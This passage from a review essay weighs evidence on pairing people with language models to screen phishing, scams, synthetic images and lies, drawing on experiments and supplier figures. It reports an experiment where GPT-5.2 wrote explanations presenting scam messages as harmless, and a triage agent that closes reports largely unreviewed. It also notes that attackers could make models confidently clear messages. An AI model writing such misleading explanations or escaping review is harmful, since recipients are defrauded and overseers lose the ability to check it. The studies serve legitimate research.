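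A group of models was much less useful than its size suggests. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the synthetic images. Tan and colleagues calculated that four independent detectors with the same average hit rate would all have missed only 9.9%. But that calculation assumes every image is equally hard to detect, whereas the models caught nearly everything from one generator and almost nothing from another. If the models' errors were independent within each generator, their published hit rates for each generator imply that all four would still have missed about 29% of the images. Most of the overlap therefore came from the mixture of easy and hard generators.

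The same mixture probably explains most of the correlation between people and models. Both did best on images from the same two generators. By a rough calculation, these shared differences in difficulty between generators would alone produce a correlation of about 0.25 on the synthetic images. Mail that mixes crude mass phishing with careful imitations of colleagues should have a similar effect.

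The correlation of 0.26 also understates the correlation in the evidence behind the verdicts, because it measures only whether each verdict was right or wrong. In the invented example with hit rates of 75% and 90%, a correlation of 0.5 in the evidence produces a correlation of 0.26 in the misses. The image figures cannot be converted directly in this way, because they pool genuine and synthetic images and rest on fewer than three human judgements per image. However, they do not rule out enough shared evidence to cancel the benefit of adding a much weaker partner.

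Tan and colleagues also found that the human majority was right and the model majority wrong on 18.8% of images, and the reverse was true on 10.4%. Both were wrong on 15.2%, so even a rule that always chose the correct majority when they differed could not exceed about 85% accuracy. Choosing between them could therefore improve accuracy, but Tan and colleagues did not test a rule for doing so.

A rule for combining the two judgements should accept a model's verdict of "synthetic", which was always correct in this test. It is harder to decide when a person calls an image synthetic and a model calls it genuine. The test had six synthetic images for every genuine one, so siding with the person would usually have been right. If only one image in ten were synthetic, most of these disagreements would be about genuine photographs, because people wrongly called 35.8% of those synthetic.

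The models' stated confidence would not have settled such disagreements. GPT-5.1 was right on 65% of images at confidence level 5 but on only 29% at level 7, the highest. Much of this drop may come from the mix of images, since a high-confidence verdict of "genuine" will often be wrong when six-sevenths of the images are fake. When Tan and colleagues combined verdict and confidence into one score, three of the four models ranked synthetic images above genuine ones more reliably than people did, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.81 against 0.69 for people.

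Correlations from other tasks are mostly positive too. In the oversight tasks of Shi and colleagues, the correlation was 0.41 between human committees and models and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. They excluded tasks on which models scored close to 100% because those left little room for improvement, so combining judgements would probably improve a very accurate fraud screener less.

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that human and model errors were positively correlated in two collections of forecasts, and tried to reverse the correlation by changing the prompt. Only one of twelve combinations of prompt and task produced a negative correlation. Telling a model to think differently from people is therefore an unreliable way to make its errors differ from theirs.

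However, models do not always share errors. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, a 2026 test on computer logs, models rarely raised the same false alarm. When models received the same events in two formats, only one of 75 false alarms occurred in both. Less overlap is expected in logs, because a log has many entries that a model could wrongly pick out, while a message has only one wrong label. Still, the result suggests that changing the format in which a model receives evidence can change its errors with little effort.

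### What is known about messages

None of the studies of phishing or scam texts described so far reports an error correlation between people and language models, and the image results are a doubtful substitute. The models in the image study never flagged a genuine image, whereas many models that screen mail flag too many legitimate messages. People also judged the images partly from everyday experience. One participant, for example, rejected a picture of burnt toast because nobody would serve it with fresh tomatoes. With an email, the person and the model read the same words, and the model's training data presumably includes much of the public advice on phishing, so their errors could overlap more than they do with images.

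On the other hand, recipients often know things that a model does not, such as whether they ordered a parcel. That knowledge is a separate source of evidence and should lower the correlation. Laboratory participants playing an invented employee don't have it, so an experiment could underestimate what real recipients add. An outside reviewer would also lack it unless they contacted the recipient or the supposed sender.

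The messages that models miss give some indirect evidence that human and model errors overlap. *Enhancing Phishing Email Identification with Large Language Models* (2025) found that the missed phishing emails included some that addressed recipients by name, mentioned their job and company, and had a clear purpose. Such details probably deceive people as well. The paper also notes that shortened links could get past the model by hiding the real destination, which a person reading the email cannot see either. In both cases, looking up the sender or the link would probably help more than a second reading.

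Models may differ more from one another on scam texts than on images. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* found that Mistral Fraud missed the fewest scams that depend on a click but the most that depend on a reply, whereas GPT-5 and the Llama models missed several kinds. But if Mistral Fraud were paired with another model and every message that either one flagged were treated as a scam, its many false alarms would remain.

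*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) tested people and a model on phishing separately and together, but its scores do not show how often both misjudged the same email. The model caught every phishing email, but 40% of the emails it flagged were legitimate, so people could improve on its verdicts only by clearing those.

Running a current model on the 146 NEST-Phish emails would give a rough first estimate of the missing correlation. With 69 phishing emails, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.24. A model that caught 90% of them would miss only seven, too few to show reliably whether people catch the ones it misses. At that hit rate, collecting 100 misses would take about 1,000 phishing emails, plus enough legitimate ones to produce a similar number of false alarms.

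## Experiments in which people decide with a machine's advice

The formulas for an ideal pair give each partner's judgement exactly the right weight, but real people have to guess that weight. To find out how well they guess, an experiment needs three scores on the same kind of item: people alone, the machine alone, and people who see the machine's advice before they decide. Comparing advised people with people alone shows whether the advice helped, and comparing them with the machine alone shows whether the people added anything to it. Many studies leave out one of the three scores, which rules out at least one of these comparisons.

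A final score also doesn't show how people used the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes when a person's first answer differs from the advice. If the advice is right, the person can switch to it (correct AI reliance) or keep the first answer (incorrect self-reliance). If the advice is wrong, the person can keep the first answer (correct self-reliance) or switch to the advice (over-reliance).

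### The average of 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported scores for people alone, the machine alone and the two together. On average, pairs did better than people alone by 0.64 on Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the scores, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

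| Experiments | Pair against the better of the two alone (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something open-ended | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| People better than the machine | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Machine better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Screening messages means choosing between fixed options. The strongest current models probably also screen better than most people, though this has not been established. If they do, then based on the table, we would expect giving a person the last word to make the result worse.

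One experiment in the collection used the same design and pool of participants for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the machine 73% and people with its advice 69%. On pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the machine 73% and people with its advice 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

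A fixed habit could produce the same pattern without any such knowledge. Suppose that people always give their own impression three times the weight of the machine's, and that the two have independent evidence. If the person has a d′ of 2 and the machine 1, this weighting is nearly right, and the pair reaches 2.2, which is higher than either alone. If the person has a d′ of 1 and the machine 2, the same weighting is badly wrong, and the pair reaches only 1.6, which is less than the machine alone.

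The results varied greatly between experiments, so the averages are a weak guide to any particular system. The baseline is whichever scored higher alone, the people or the machine. This biases the comparison slightly against the pair, because when the two are about equally good, one scores higher partly by chance. The gain of 0.46 is more convincing because it appeared despite this bias. Most of the experiments predate the use of language models as advisers.

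### People with a lie detector

Three linked studies tested the pairing on written lies, where the machine was better than people.

Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, collected 1,640 descriptions of plans for the coming week. Some writers described their own plans and others pretended that a stranger's plans were theirs. A classifier learned to tell the two kinds of description apart by the kinds of words in them. Then 586 people judged 325 of the descriptions on a slider from "certainly truthful" to "certainly deceptive". For one group, the slider started in the middle. For a second group, it started at the classifier's score and could move anywhere, but for a third group it could move only 10 points from that score.

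von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, used similar statements with money at stake. Each of 2,040 judges read one statement and earned a bonus for a correct verdict, while an accusation could cost the writer a bonus. Some judges always saw the algorithm's label, some could buy it for £0.05, and some judged without it. A fourth group could ask for the label but never received it.

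Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, used an invented detector so that they could control its accuracy. The 373 participants each judged ten accounts of events such as car accidents and operations. They saw the detector's verdicts, each with one of five levels of confidence. They were told that the detector was either 54% or 89% accurate, and its verdicts were right about that often.

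The table gives accuracy for the two earlier studies and the AUC for the latest.

| Study and form of advice | People alone | Machine alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and Verschuere, free to overrule | 50% | 69% | 51% |
| Kleinberg and Verschuere, 10-point limit | 50% | 69% | 67% |
| von Schenk and colleagues, label always shown | 46% | 67% | 56% |
| von Schenk and colleagues, label for sale | 46% | 67% | 51% |
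| Loconte and colleagues, 89% detector | not measured | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Loconte and colleagues, 54% detector | not measured | 0.54 | 0.57 |

People did not significantly improve on the machine in any case. The difference between 0.54 and 0.57 may be due to chance. Loconte and colleagues had no unaided group, so their experiment cannot show how much the detector helped people. The 89% version almost certainly did help, since unaided people usually detect lies at about chance level.

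According to Kleinberg and Verschuere's published counts, people who could freely overrule the classifier reversed 53% of its correct verdicts and 54% of its wrong ones. Their reversals were therefore no better than random.

Yet these people and the classifier often erred on different statements. On 17% of all statements, the unaided group was right and the classifier was wrong, and someone who always picked the correct answer when the two disagreed would have reached 86% accuracy. The correlation between their errors was about −0.06. Different errors are useful only if the person has some real ability, because a coin would also be right on about half of the classifier's errors. The unaided group's d′ was about 0.1, so the pair was less promising than the usual argument for pairing would suggest.

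The 10-point limit prevented most of the damage. The pair separated lies from truths almost as well as the classifier alone, with an AUC of 0.74 against 0.75. The adjustments mainly made the pair less likely to accuse writers of lying. It caught 60% of the lies instead of 76%, and it accused 26% of the honest writers instead of 40%. An operator could make the same trade by moving the classifier's threshold, without paying anyone to read the messages.

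In the study by von Schenk and colleagues, advice helped people detect lies. The published rates imply that always showing the machine's label raised the share of lies that judges caught from about 16% to 37%, while the share of honest writers they accused stayed at 23% or 24%. But judges agreed with 87% of the labels that called a statement true and only 40% of those that called it false.

About a third of the judges who could ask for the label did so, and those who received it went along with 85% of its accusations. Von Schenk and colleagues point out that the results for the group that always saw the label are what one would expect if a third of the judges followed it and the rest ignored it. Partial reliance by every judge would explain the results about as well, and because each judge saw only one statement, the experiment can't show which happened. This matters to employers because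 a team in which some people follow the label and others ignore it needs different training from one in which everyone relies on it partially.

### Confident accusations

Loconte and colleagues found that people's ratings moved further from a detector's score as its confidence rose, especially when it called an account a lie. They had expected people to stay closer to a good detector when it was more confident. On a 100-point scale, people moved the score an average of 19 points towards the truthful end when the detector called an account a lie, and 5 points towards the deceptive end when it called an account truthful. For accounts it called lies, the shift was 22 points when people believed the detector was 54% accurate and 17 points when they believed it was 89% accurate.

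The paper's title calls this rejection, which may be too strong. A confident verdict lies near the end of the scale, so a more moderate rating is further from it, even when the person agrees. The two averages would result if people gave the detector's score half its weight and added about 7 points in the writer's favour. People following that rule would move a very confident accusation by about 30 points and a hesitant one by about 9, even with no aversion to confidence. A better test would be to count how often people ended up on the opposite side of the midpoint from the detector at each level of confidence.

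However, halving every score and adding a constant would have left the AUC at 0.90. The AUC fell to 0.76, which means that people's own impressions worsened the ranking of the accounts.

The detector's stated confidence was also deliberately unrelated to its accuracy. To produce a wrong verdict, the program reversed the label but kept the randomly assigned confidence level, so high-confidence verdicts were wrong as often as low-confidence ones. An ideal user of the 89% detector would have trusted both equally. A real classifier's confidence usually gives some indication of whether it is right, so the experiment is better evidence of how people react to stated confidence than of how much harm those reactions do in practice.

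### Would a reviewer of messages do the same?

Loconte and colleagues offer three explanations: people overestimate their ability to spot lies, believe others by default, and are reluctant to accuse someone wrongly. Each explanation applies differently to a person who reviews messages from strangers.

The finding that people overestimate themselves probably carries over best to phishing. Participants who thought they were better than the detector departed further from its judgements (a correlation of 0.34), and even those with the 89% detector rated themselves slightly above it on average. Canfield's participants were similarly overconfident about phishing. But trusting one's own judgement is less of a mistake with phishing than with lies, because people judge lies at chance level, while those tested by Winokur and colleagues were right on 82% of emails.

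According to truth-default theory, which Loconte and colleagues draw on, people assume honesty until something, such as an alarm on a message, makes them suspicious. This describes recipients better than reviewers, because a reviewer who sees only flagged messages has no reason to start from trust. However, laboratory participants tend to trust email even when they know they are looking for phishing, so reviewers may keep a weaker form of this default.

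Reluctance to accuse should matter least for anonymous mail, because quarantining a stranger's message embarrasses nobody. It may matter more when the message appears to come from a director or a long-standing supplier, the kind of sender a careful attacker imitates. There is little evidence for this explanation. Loconte and colleagues did not tell participants of any consequences for the writers, and in the study by von Schenk and colleagues, people's expected guilt did not predict whether they asked for the label. Neither reluctance to accuse nor a tendency to believe by default explains why people also made confident favourable verdicts less favourable.

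A fourth possibility is that people habitually ignore accusations, which is sensible outside the laboratory but looks irrational in a test with equal numbers of lies and truths. In the study by von Schenk and colleagues, half the statements were lies, and 63% of the algorithm's accusations were right. If only 5.6% had been lies, the share of email that Cloudflare estimates is malicious, about 9% of the accusations would have been right, and a judge who dismissed them would usually have been correct.

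### Under-use without anyone to accuse

People also make poor use of a machine's advice on tasks other than detecting lies. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) asked people to judge whether images of random dots contained more blue or more orange, both alone and with an aid that was right 93% of the time. They compared each person's aided sensitivity with the predictions of seven rules for combining two judgements, from the statistical ideal down to tossing a coin whenever the person and the aid disagree.

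Those rules lead to large differences in accuracy. Suppose a person with a d′ of 1.5 and no bias, who is right 77% of the time, works with such an aid. If the person and the aid have independent evidence, the ideal pair would be right 95% of the time. Always following the aid would give 93%, following it in 93% of disagreements would give 92%, and settling disagreements by coin toss would give 85%.

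Participants' aided sensitivity came closest to the two least efficient of the seven rules, well short of the ideal. Showing the strength of the aid's evidence along with its verdict made little difference. The study tested people alone, the aid alone and the two together, and of these experiments it shows most clearly what people could have achieved. Calling a picture orange accuses no one, so reluctance to accuse cannot be the main reason for such losses in general. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* also found inefficient use of an aid, in a task closer to security work.

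When people give a machine's advice too little weight, they lose more as the machine improves. Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave people aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. Only the two better aids improved people's performance. People gave all three too little weight, but this made little difference with the 60% aid and wasted much of the benefit of the 96% aid. If this carries over to mail, replacing a monitor's model with a better one will improve the reviewer's decisions by less than the model's own test results suggest.

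### Advice about phishing emails

*Bridging Expertise Gaps* is the only one of these experiments to report all three scores for phishing. Its 34 participants, most of whom had doctorates, judged six emails and had a chatbot's help with three of them. The chatbot was based on Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and participants could ask it questions before deciding.

| | Precision | Hit rate | F1 |
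|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 60% | 100% | 0.75 |
| People alone | 73% | 91% | 0.81 |
| People with the model | 77% | 94% | 0.84 |

People working with the model did better than either people or the model alone. People alone also did better than the model alone, which is the condition in which Vaccaro and colleagues found gains from pairing. But the evidence is weak. The published rates are consistent with 35 false alarms on 102 legitimate emails (34%) for people alone and 15 on 50 (30%) for people with the model. Chance could easily produce that difference, as well as the difference in hit rates. The study also used only three phishing and three legitimate emails, so the result might change with a different six.

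The model's score when working alone may be too low a standard for judging the pair. A hit rate of 100% and a precision of 60% would result from flagging all three phishing emails and two of the three legitimate ones, an accuracy of 67%. In conversation, however, 79% of the chatbot's replies were accurate, 12% were inconclusive and 9% were wrong. A fairer test of complementarity would compare the pair with someone who adopted the chatbot's final verdict in each conversation.

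People changed a wrong answer to match correct advice in 14 cases, gave up a correct answer for wrong advice in 3, and kept a wrong answer despite correct advice in 8. These figures suggest that under-reliance was more common than over-reliance, but wrong advice was also rarer than correct advice. The paper's three categories leave out cases in which people rightly rejected wrong advice, so the share of wrong advice that misled people is unknown.

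The odds that participants followed the chatbot were nearly five times as high when it stated its verdict in definite terms. This need not contradict the finding that people depart further from confident verdicts, because one study recorded whether people accepted a verdict and the other how far their rating lay from it. A person can accept a confident verdict while giving a more cautious rating. A confident tone also persuaded people when the chatbot was wrong, so an attacker who could make a model confidently clear a message would benefit from both the wrong verdict and the tone.

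### Warnings during a scam call

In *SCRIPTMIND*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied a scam in which the caller poses as a prosecutor. They trained small language models on 571 Korean cases to detect the scam, predict the caller's next statement and explain its purpose. The best model was 98% accurate. ChatGPT-4o, without this training, was 90% accurate, and nearly all its errors were false alarms about genuine police calls.

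In the human experiment, 98 people heard and read 40 statements from a fake prosecutor. The researchers had told them that the caller might be a real prosecutor or a scammer. One group received no warnings, another received a single warning when the caller asked for financial information, and a third saw the model's prediction of the caller's next statement at every stage. The table shows each group's average suspicion.

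| Stage of the call | No warning | Single warning | Prediction at every stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introducing a fake case | 5.07 | 5.40 | 5.63 |
| Alleging involvement | 4.80 | 4.77 | 5.60 |
| Setting up a recorded interview | 4.13 | 3.87 | 4.63 |
| Asking for financial information | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| Announcing a summons | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

The groups differed significantly only in the last two stages. Kim and colleagues report that a single warning was no better than none overall and conclude that continuous predictions work better. Their averages give little support to that conclusion. Once the continuous-prediction and single-warning groups had both received a warning, they differed by only 0.27 and 0.10 points, while the single-warning group was 1.2 points more suspicious than the unwarned group at the final stage. If the overall comparison covered the whole call, it included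 three stages before the single-warning group was warned.

The advance notice also limits the result, because everyone was suspicious from the start and real victims usually aren't. That suspicion may have left less room for warnings to help, or made people more willing to accept them.

The experiment measured suspicion but not accuracy. No participant heard a genuine prosecutor, so the results do not show whether the warnings made people better at recognizing fraud or only more suspicious of any official call. The researchers did not measure whether people would have hung up or paid. The experiment therefore gives no human hit rate or false-alarm rate, with or without the model.

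### Explanations that mislead

A correct scam warning can come with a bad explanation. In *Grounded but Misleading*, An, Ng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 write explanations for scam messages that a detector had already caught. Some explained the danger, while others pointed to the same suspicious words but presented them as harmless, for example by calling a threat to suspend a bank account a routine security procedure.

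Twenty-eight people rated these explanations from 1 to 5. Explanations that conveyed the danger scored about 4.0 to 4.4 on most qualities. Misleading ones that cited the detector's evidence scored 3.00 for helpfulness and 3.14 for reasoning, but 3.66 for how well they seemed to be based on the message. People noticed something was wrong with the misleading explanations but still gave them some credit for quoting the evidence.

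The study does not show whether such an explanation would persuade anyone to trust a scam. Every message was a scam, and the rating criteria revealed this by including how well the explanation helped someone understand why the message was risky. A recipient who does not know the message is a scam might find the harmless reading far more convincing. An and colleagues collected no verdicts on the messages, so the study has no score for people alone or for people with either kind of explanation.

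*APOLLO* (2024) tested warnings written by a GPT model, including one that wrongly flagged a legitimate email. Users found the explanations understandable, and none said they would continue to the website. They rated the legitimate email as less dangerous than the others, which suggests that a good explanation can help people recognise a false alarm. But if nobody would have continued from the legitimate email either, the warning would still have kept them from a genuine site. Stated intentions are also a poor substitute for behaviour, because people shown a warning in a study know the sensible answer.

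### Recovering the loss

A defender of pairing can reply that these experiments tested untrained people with poor tools, and that better training, a better interface or a fixed rule for combining the person's and the machine's judgements would recover the lost accuracy.

The evidence on whether interface design helps is mixed. Bartlett and McCarley, in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, changed how an aid displayed its judgement and found no effect on how much people depended on it. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor stated confidence significantly affected how pairs performed. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the machine's answer was easy compared with solving the task alone. By that standard, "the link leads to a different company" is a useful explanation for a phishing alarm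 because a reviewer can check it in seconds. "The tone is manipulative" is less useful because the reviewer has to judge the whole message again to check it.

According to the same summary, people rely less on wrong advice if they must decide before they see it. This helps with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of it: acting on incorrect advice and overlooking problems that the machine failed to flag. A mail monitor can lead to the second form, since most messages arrive without an alarm and people may assume that those messages are safe. In the study by von Schenk and colleagues, judges accused 13% of writers the algorithm had cleared, compared with 19% of writers when no algorithm was available.

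Having people decide before they see the machine's advice is a remedy for relying on it too much, but people in the lie-detection and dot experiments mostly relied on it too little. Deciding first could make them defend their own answer against the advice. An organisation would need to find out which mistake its reviewers make before choosing a remedy.

The evidence for training is more indirect. Knowing that the detector was 89% accurate brought people's judgments closer to its verdicts, but not nearly close enough. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, performance rose over the session whether people began with or without the chatbot, which may reflect learning or just practice. Loconte and colleagues suggest telling people how poor they are at detecting lies, but did not test this. The equivalent for phishing would be to show reviewers how often they were right when they overruled the monitor,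 using messages whose true status the organisation had confirmed.

A fixed rule avoids the problem of reliance because the person no longer decides how much weight to give the machine's advice. The 10-point limit in Kleinberg and Verschuere's experiment is the best evidence that such a rule can prevent harm. The limit did not produce a gain, and neither would the other obvious rule, giving people only the uncertain cases. On the 101 statements that the classifier rated as 45% to 55% likely to be lies, unaided people were right 47% of the time and the classifier 56%.

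Dividing the work in advance is another kind of fixed rule. In screening, the machine might judge the text while the person phones the supposed sender. Only three of the experiments collected by Vaccaro and colleagues gave people and the machine separate parts of a task. Their average gain was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a large benefit or a moderate loss.

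Lie detection was a hard test for fixed rules because no weighting can extract information from people who have none. Fixed rules have better prospects in phishing. If people like those in the study by Winokur and colleagues had evidence independent of a model's, a formula with the best weights could combine their scores with the model's and raise its d′ from 3.0 to about 3.6. None of these experiments tried such a formula on messages. In a test, people could rate each message without seeing the model's advice, and the formula's accuracy could then be compared with that of the model alone and that of people who were free to overrule the model.

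## Evidence from screening systems in use

Employers, phone companies and AI developers already divide the screening of messages between people and models. Usually either the person or the model sees only the messages the other passes on, unlike in experiments where both judge every message. These systems' records are rarely complete enough to calculate both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate.

### Employees who report phishing

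In company email, a filter checks each message first, and employees receive the ones it lets through. Many companies also give employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes a 15-month study of this arrangement at a company with more than 56,000 employees. The company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees during their normal work, without telling them about the study.

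Because the company knew which emails were simulated, the researchers could count misses. Participants reported 9.4% of the 117,864 simulated emails and clicked on 5.7%, so about 85% drew neither a report nor a recorded click. Some recipients who did neither presumably recognised the fraud and deleted the email, and others may never have opened it.

Even if employees report only 9% of phishing emails, they can expose a mass campaign, because the company needs only one report. About 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a campaign reached 100 employees, at least one would very probably report it within five minutes. This is slightly optimistic, because if employees act independently and report at the average rate, the chance is about 61% within five minutes and about 96% within thirty. Office workers who often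 used computers reported 22% of the simulated emails, and at that rate the five-minute chance rises to 89%. Someone who receives a spear-phishing email sent only to them can't rely on colleagues to report it.

The reports were 68% accurate, or 79% if reporting spam counts as correct. However, the published counts suggest that these figures include simulated emails, which made up about 60% of all reports. Of the 7,191 other reports, 3,531 concerned harmless emails, 2,371 concerned spam or unwanted newsletters, and the rest, about 18%, concerned phishing or otherwise malicious emails. That 18% is a better guide to how often reports identify malicious emails when an employer sends no simulations.

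IT staff had few reports to review because a commercial filter examined every report first, using slower checks and stricter settings than the company's main filter. Staff decided 689 cases, about 1.5 a day for some 21,000 employees with the reporting button, and overruled the commercial filter in 50 of them. That filter alone decided the other 6,500 or so, and the researchers mostly had to rely on its verdicts when they calculated accuracy. If it was wrong as often in those cases, it made about 470 more errors. The true number is probably lower, because staff probably handled the more doubtful reports.

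The study also tested warnings like those that email services such as Gmail place above messages that seem suspicious, but not suspicious enough to block. Participants who saw no warnings clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 times for those who saw a short warning and 1,289 for those who saw a detailed one. This is good field evidence that warnings can work, but the company put them only on its simulated phishing, so they were never wrong. Employees would probably heed a model's warnings less if some of them appeared on genuine invoices.

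### An agent that closes reports

Some companies now put a language model between the employee and the analyst. Microsoft sells an agent that examines each email an employee reports, along with its links and attachments. The agent closes the case if it judges the report a false alarm, and otherwise leaves it open for an analyst. Analysts can reverse either verdict, but they have no particular reason to look at closed cases, so in practice the agent can overrule the employee without anyone checking. An email reaches the agent only if an employee reports it. Microsoft has since renamed the agent the Security Alert Triage Agent and extended it to other kinds of security alert.

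The best evidence on this arrangement comes from a supplier's own trial, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). In the trial, 167 outside security analysts each judged 25 emails, drawn from 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts had found 11 of the 93 malicious. One group worked alone, another saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, and a third received the emails in the agent's order of priority without knowing an agent was involved. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono altered some of its verdicts to see how analysts would respond to errors.

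| Email and agent's verdict | Called malicious by analysts alone | Called malicious by analysts who saw the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent right | 82% | 88% |
| Malicious, agent wrong | 83% | 54% |
| Legitimate, agent right | 35% | 14% |
| Legitimate, agent wrong | 48% | 54% |

The first column gives some of the missing error rates for professional analysts. A hit rate of 82% and a false-alarm rate of 35% give a d′ of about 1.3 and a c of about −0.3. The lay participants in the NEST-Phish study had a higher d′, 1.9, but every email in Bono's trial had already looked suspicious to an employee. The negative c means that the analysts leaned towards flagging emails, which suits the trial's scoring of four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one.

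Bono calculated that analysts who reviewed only the emails flagged by the agent would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts working alone. About 83% of the gain came from skipping the reports that the agent had closed. The F1 score rose from 0.53 to 0.93, but the agent alone would have scored 1.00 on the same emails. The combined score was lower because the analysts cleared 12% of the malicious emails that the agent had correctly flagged.

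The agent's perfect score also comes from too small a test to rely on. Catching all 11 malicious emails is compatible with a true hit rate as low as 76%. Bono therefore modelled an agent with a hit rate and a precision of 80%, which the paper describes as close to Microsoft's internal results on large random samples. In this model, analysts and agent together scored 0.77, slightly below the agent's 0.80 on its own, and the analysts would have cleared about one malicious email for every false alarm they removed. The pair did better than the analysts alone but no better than the agent alone, as in most of the experiments collected by Vaccaro and colleagues.

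If 11.8% of reports are malicious, as in Bono's sample, and the agent catches 80% of them, it would wrongly close about 24 malicious emails in every 1,000 reports. Analysts would catch none of these if the cases were closed unseen, but those who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict still caught 54% of such emails, compared with 83% for those who saw no verdict. This suggests that showing closed cases to analysts would help, although Bono argues that the benefit would be small because analysts tend to agree with the agent. Reading every closed case would use up most of the time saved, since each email took about two minutes, but reading a sample would not.

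Restricting when a model may close a case can also keep it from dismissing some attacks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested this on simulated computer-security alerts, though judging alerts is a different task from judging messages. Trained models closed 89% to 99% of the false alarms but also closed real attacks. One rule let a model close an alert only when it was highly confident and rated the risk below a set limit. With this rule, the model kept open 6 of the 17 attacks it had closed without it, but it also left 4.6 more false alarms open a day.

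### Scam warnings on phones

On a phone, the model usually examines the message or call first, and the recipient then decides what to do. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* describes warnings about text conversations with people outside the user's contacts. The user can dismiss a warning or report and block the sender. WhatsApp's Scam Alert, which Meta (2026) began testing with a limited group in August 2026, is similar but optional. Its users can also mark a chat as trusted, which stops further warnings there. If no warning appears, the recipient has to judge the message or call without the model's help.

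To protect privacy, Scam Alert sends Meta only approximate totals of warnings and of users' responses to them. Meta plans to use the responses to estimate false alarms. But a user deceived by a scammer will mark the chat as trusted, so a correct warning can be counted as a false alarm. Neither total includes scams that the model missed. Meta publishes the model, so outside researchers could measure false alarms and missed scams on their own sets of messages.

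Most published figures for phone warnings come from suppliers, and they leave out much of what a comparison requires.

| Service | Published figure | False alarms | Base rate | How misses were found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, calls and messages | 10 billion blocked or flagged a month | not given | not given | not given |
| LG Uplus, calls | 95% accuracy, 5,500 detections a month | not given | not given | not given |
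| KT, calls | 97.2% accuracy | some on billing calls, no rate | not given | not given |
| ScamShield, calls and messages | 86% precision, 85.8% hit rate | 14% of flags | not given | not given |

Google's total in *Staying One Step Ahead* includes every call or message that its systems blocked or warned about, so false alarms make it larger. As evidence of quality, Google also cites user surveys and a phone comparison that it paid for. The figures for LG Uplus, a South Korean phone company that uses a compact language model, come from a case study by GSMA (2025), the mobile operators' trade association.

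KT, another South Korean phone company, claims an accuracy of 97.2%, but a high accuracy figure can mean little when few calls are fraudulent. *Samsung Electronics, 3 mobile carriers detect voice phishing in real time* (Kim, 2026) reports that KT's service handled 46.8 million calls in 2025 and, by KT's estimate, prevented 3,000 cases of phishing. If 97.2% were the share of all calls judged correctly, the service would have misjudged about 1.3 million of them, and a service that never gave a warning would almost certainly have been more accurate.

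KT's earlier figure of 90.3% covered only 1,528 calls that the service had flagged and KT could verify, according to the trade publication Commsrisk, so it is closer to a measure of precision. The Asia Business Daily's *KT AI Voice Phishing Detection Service Prevents 16 Billion KRW in Damage* reports that KT confirmed 392 of these calls, or 26%, as being on a police blacklist or as impersonations of police or prosecutors. The precision could be anywhere from 26% to 90%, depending on how sound KT's evidence was for the rest. KT multiplied the 392 calls by the average loss in a phishing case to claim 16 billion won in prevented losses, which assumes that every call would otherwise have succeeded.

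ScamShield, an app from a Singapore government team, has the most informative figures. Open Government Products' *ScamShield* gives both precision and hit rate for the third quarter of 2026, and both had fallen. Precision dropped by six percentage points, so the share of flags that were false rose from 8% to 14%. The hit rate is harder to interpret without knowing how the team found the misses. If it learned of them from users' reports, the figure leaves out scams that nobody noticed. For example, if the app caught 858 of 1,000 known scams but another 500 went unnoticed, its true hit rate would be 57%.

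The same team ran one of the few field tests of whether advice changes what people do. It sent users eight weekly alerts about current scams, and 97% of the surveyed users who had read one found it useful. But only about 2% of eligible users read each alert. The team could not establish that the alerts led to more checks, more reports or better protection, and it removed the feature. User satisfaction in suppliers' surveys is therefore weak evidence that warnings prevent fraud.

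### AI developers' monitoring

AI developers can intervene earlier, when someone asks a model to write a fraudulent message. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes using versions of Claude as classifiers to check conversations as they happen. The company can respond by giving the model extra instructions, stopping its reply or banning the account. Human reviewers also help with enforcement, and banned users can appeal.

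In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals across all kinds of violation and overturned 1,700 bans, equal to about 3% of the appeals. This is not a false-alarm rate, because the appeals leave out some wrongly banned users and include some who did break the rules. The classifier's task is also harder in one respect than a mail filter's, because the developer usually can't see what name the user sends the finished message under or who receives it.

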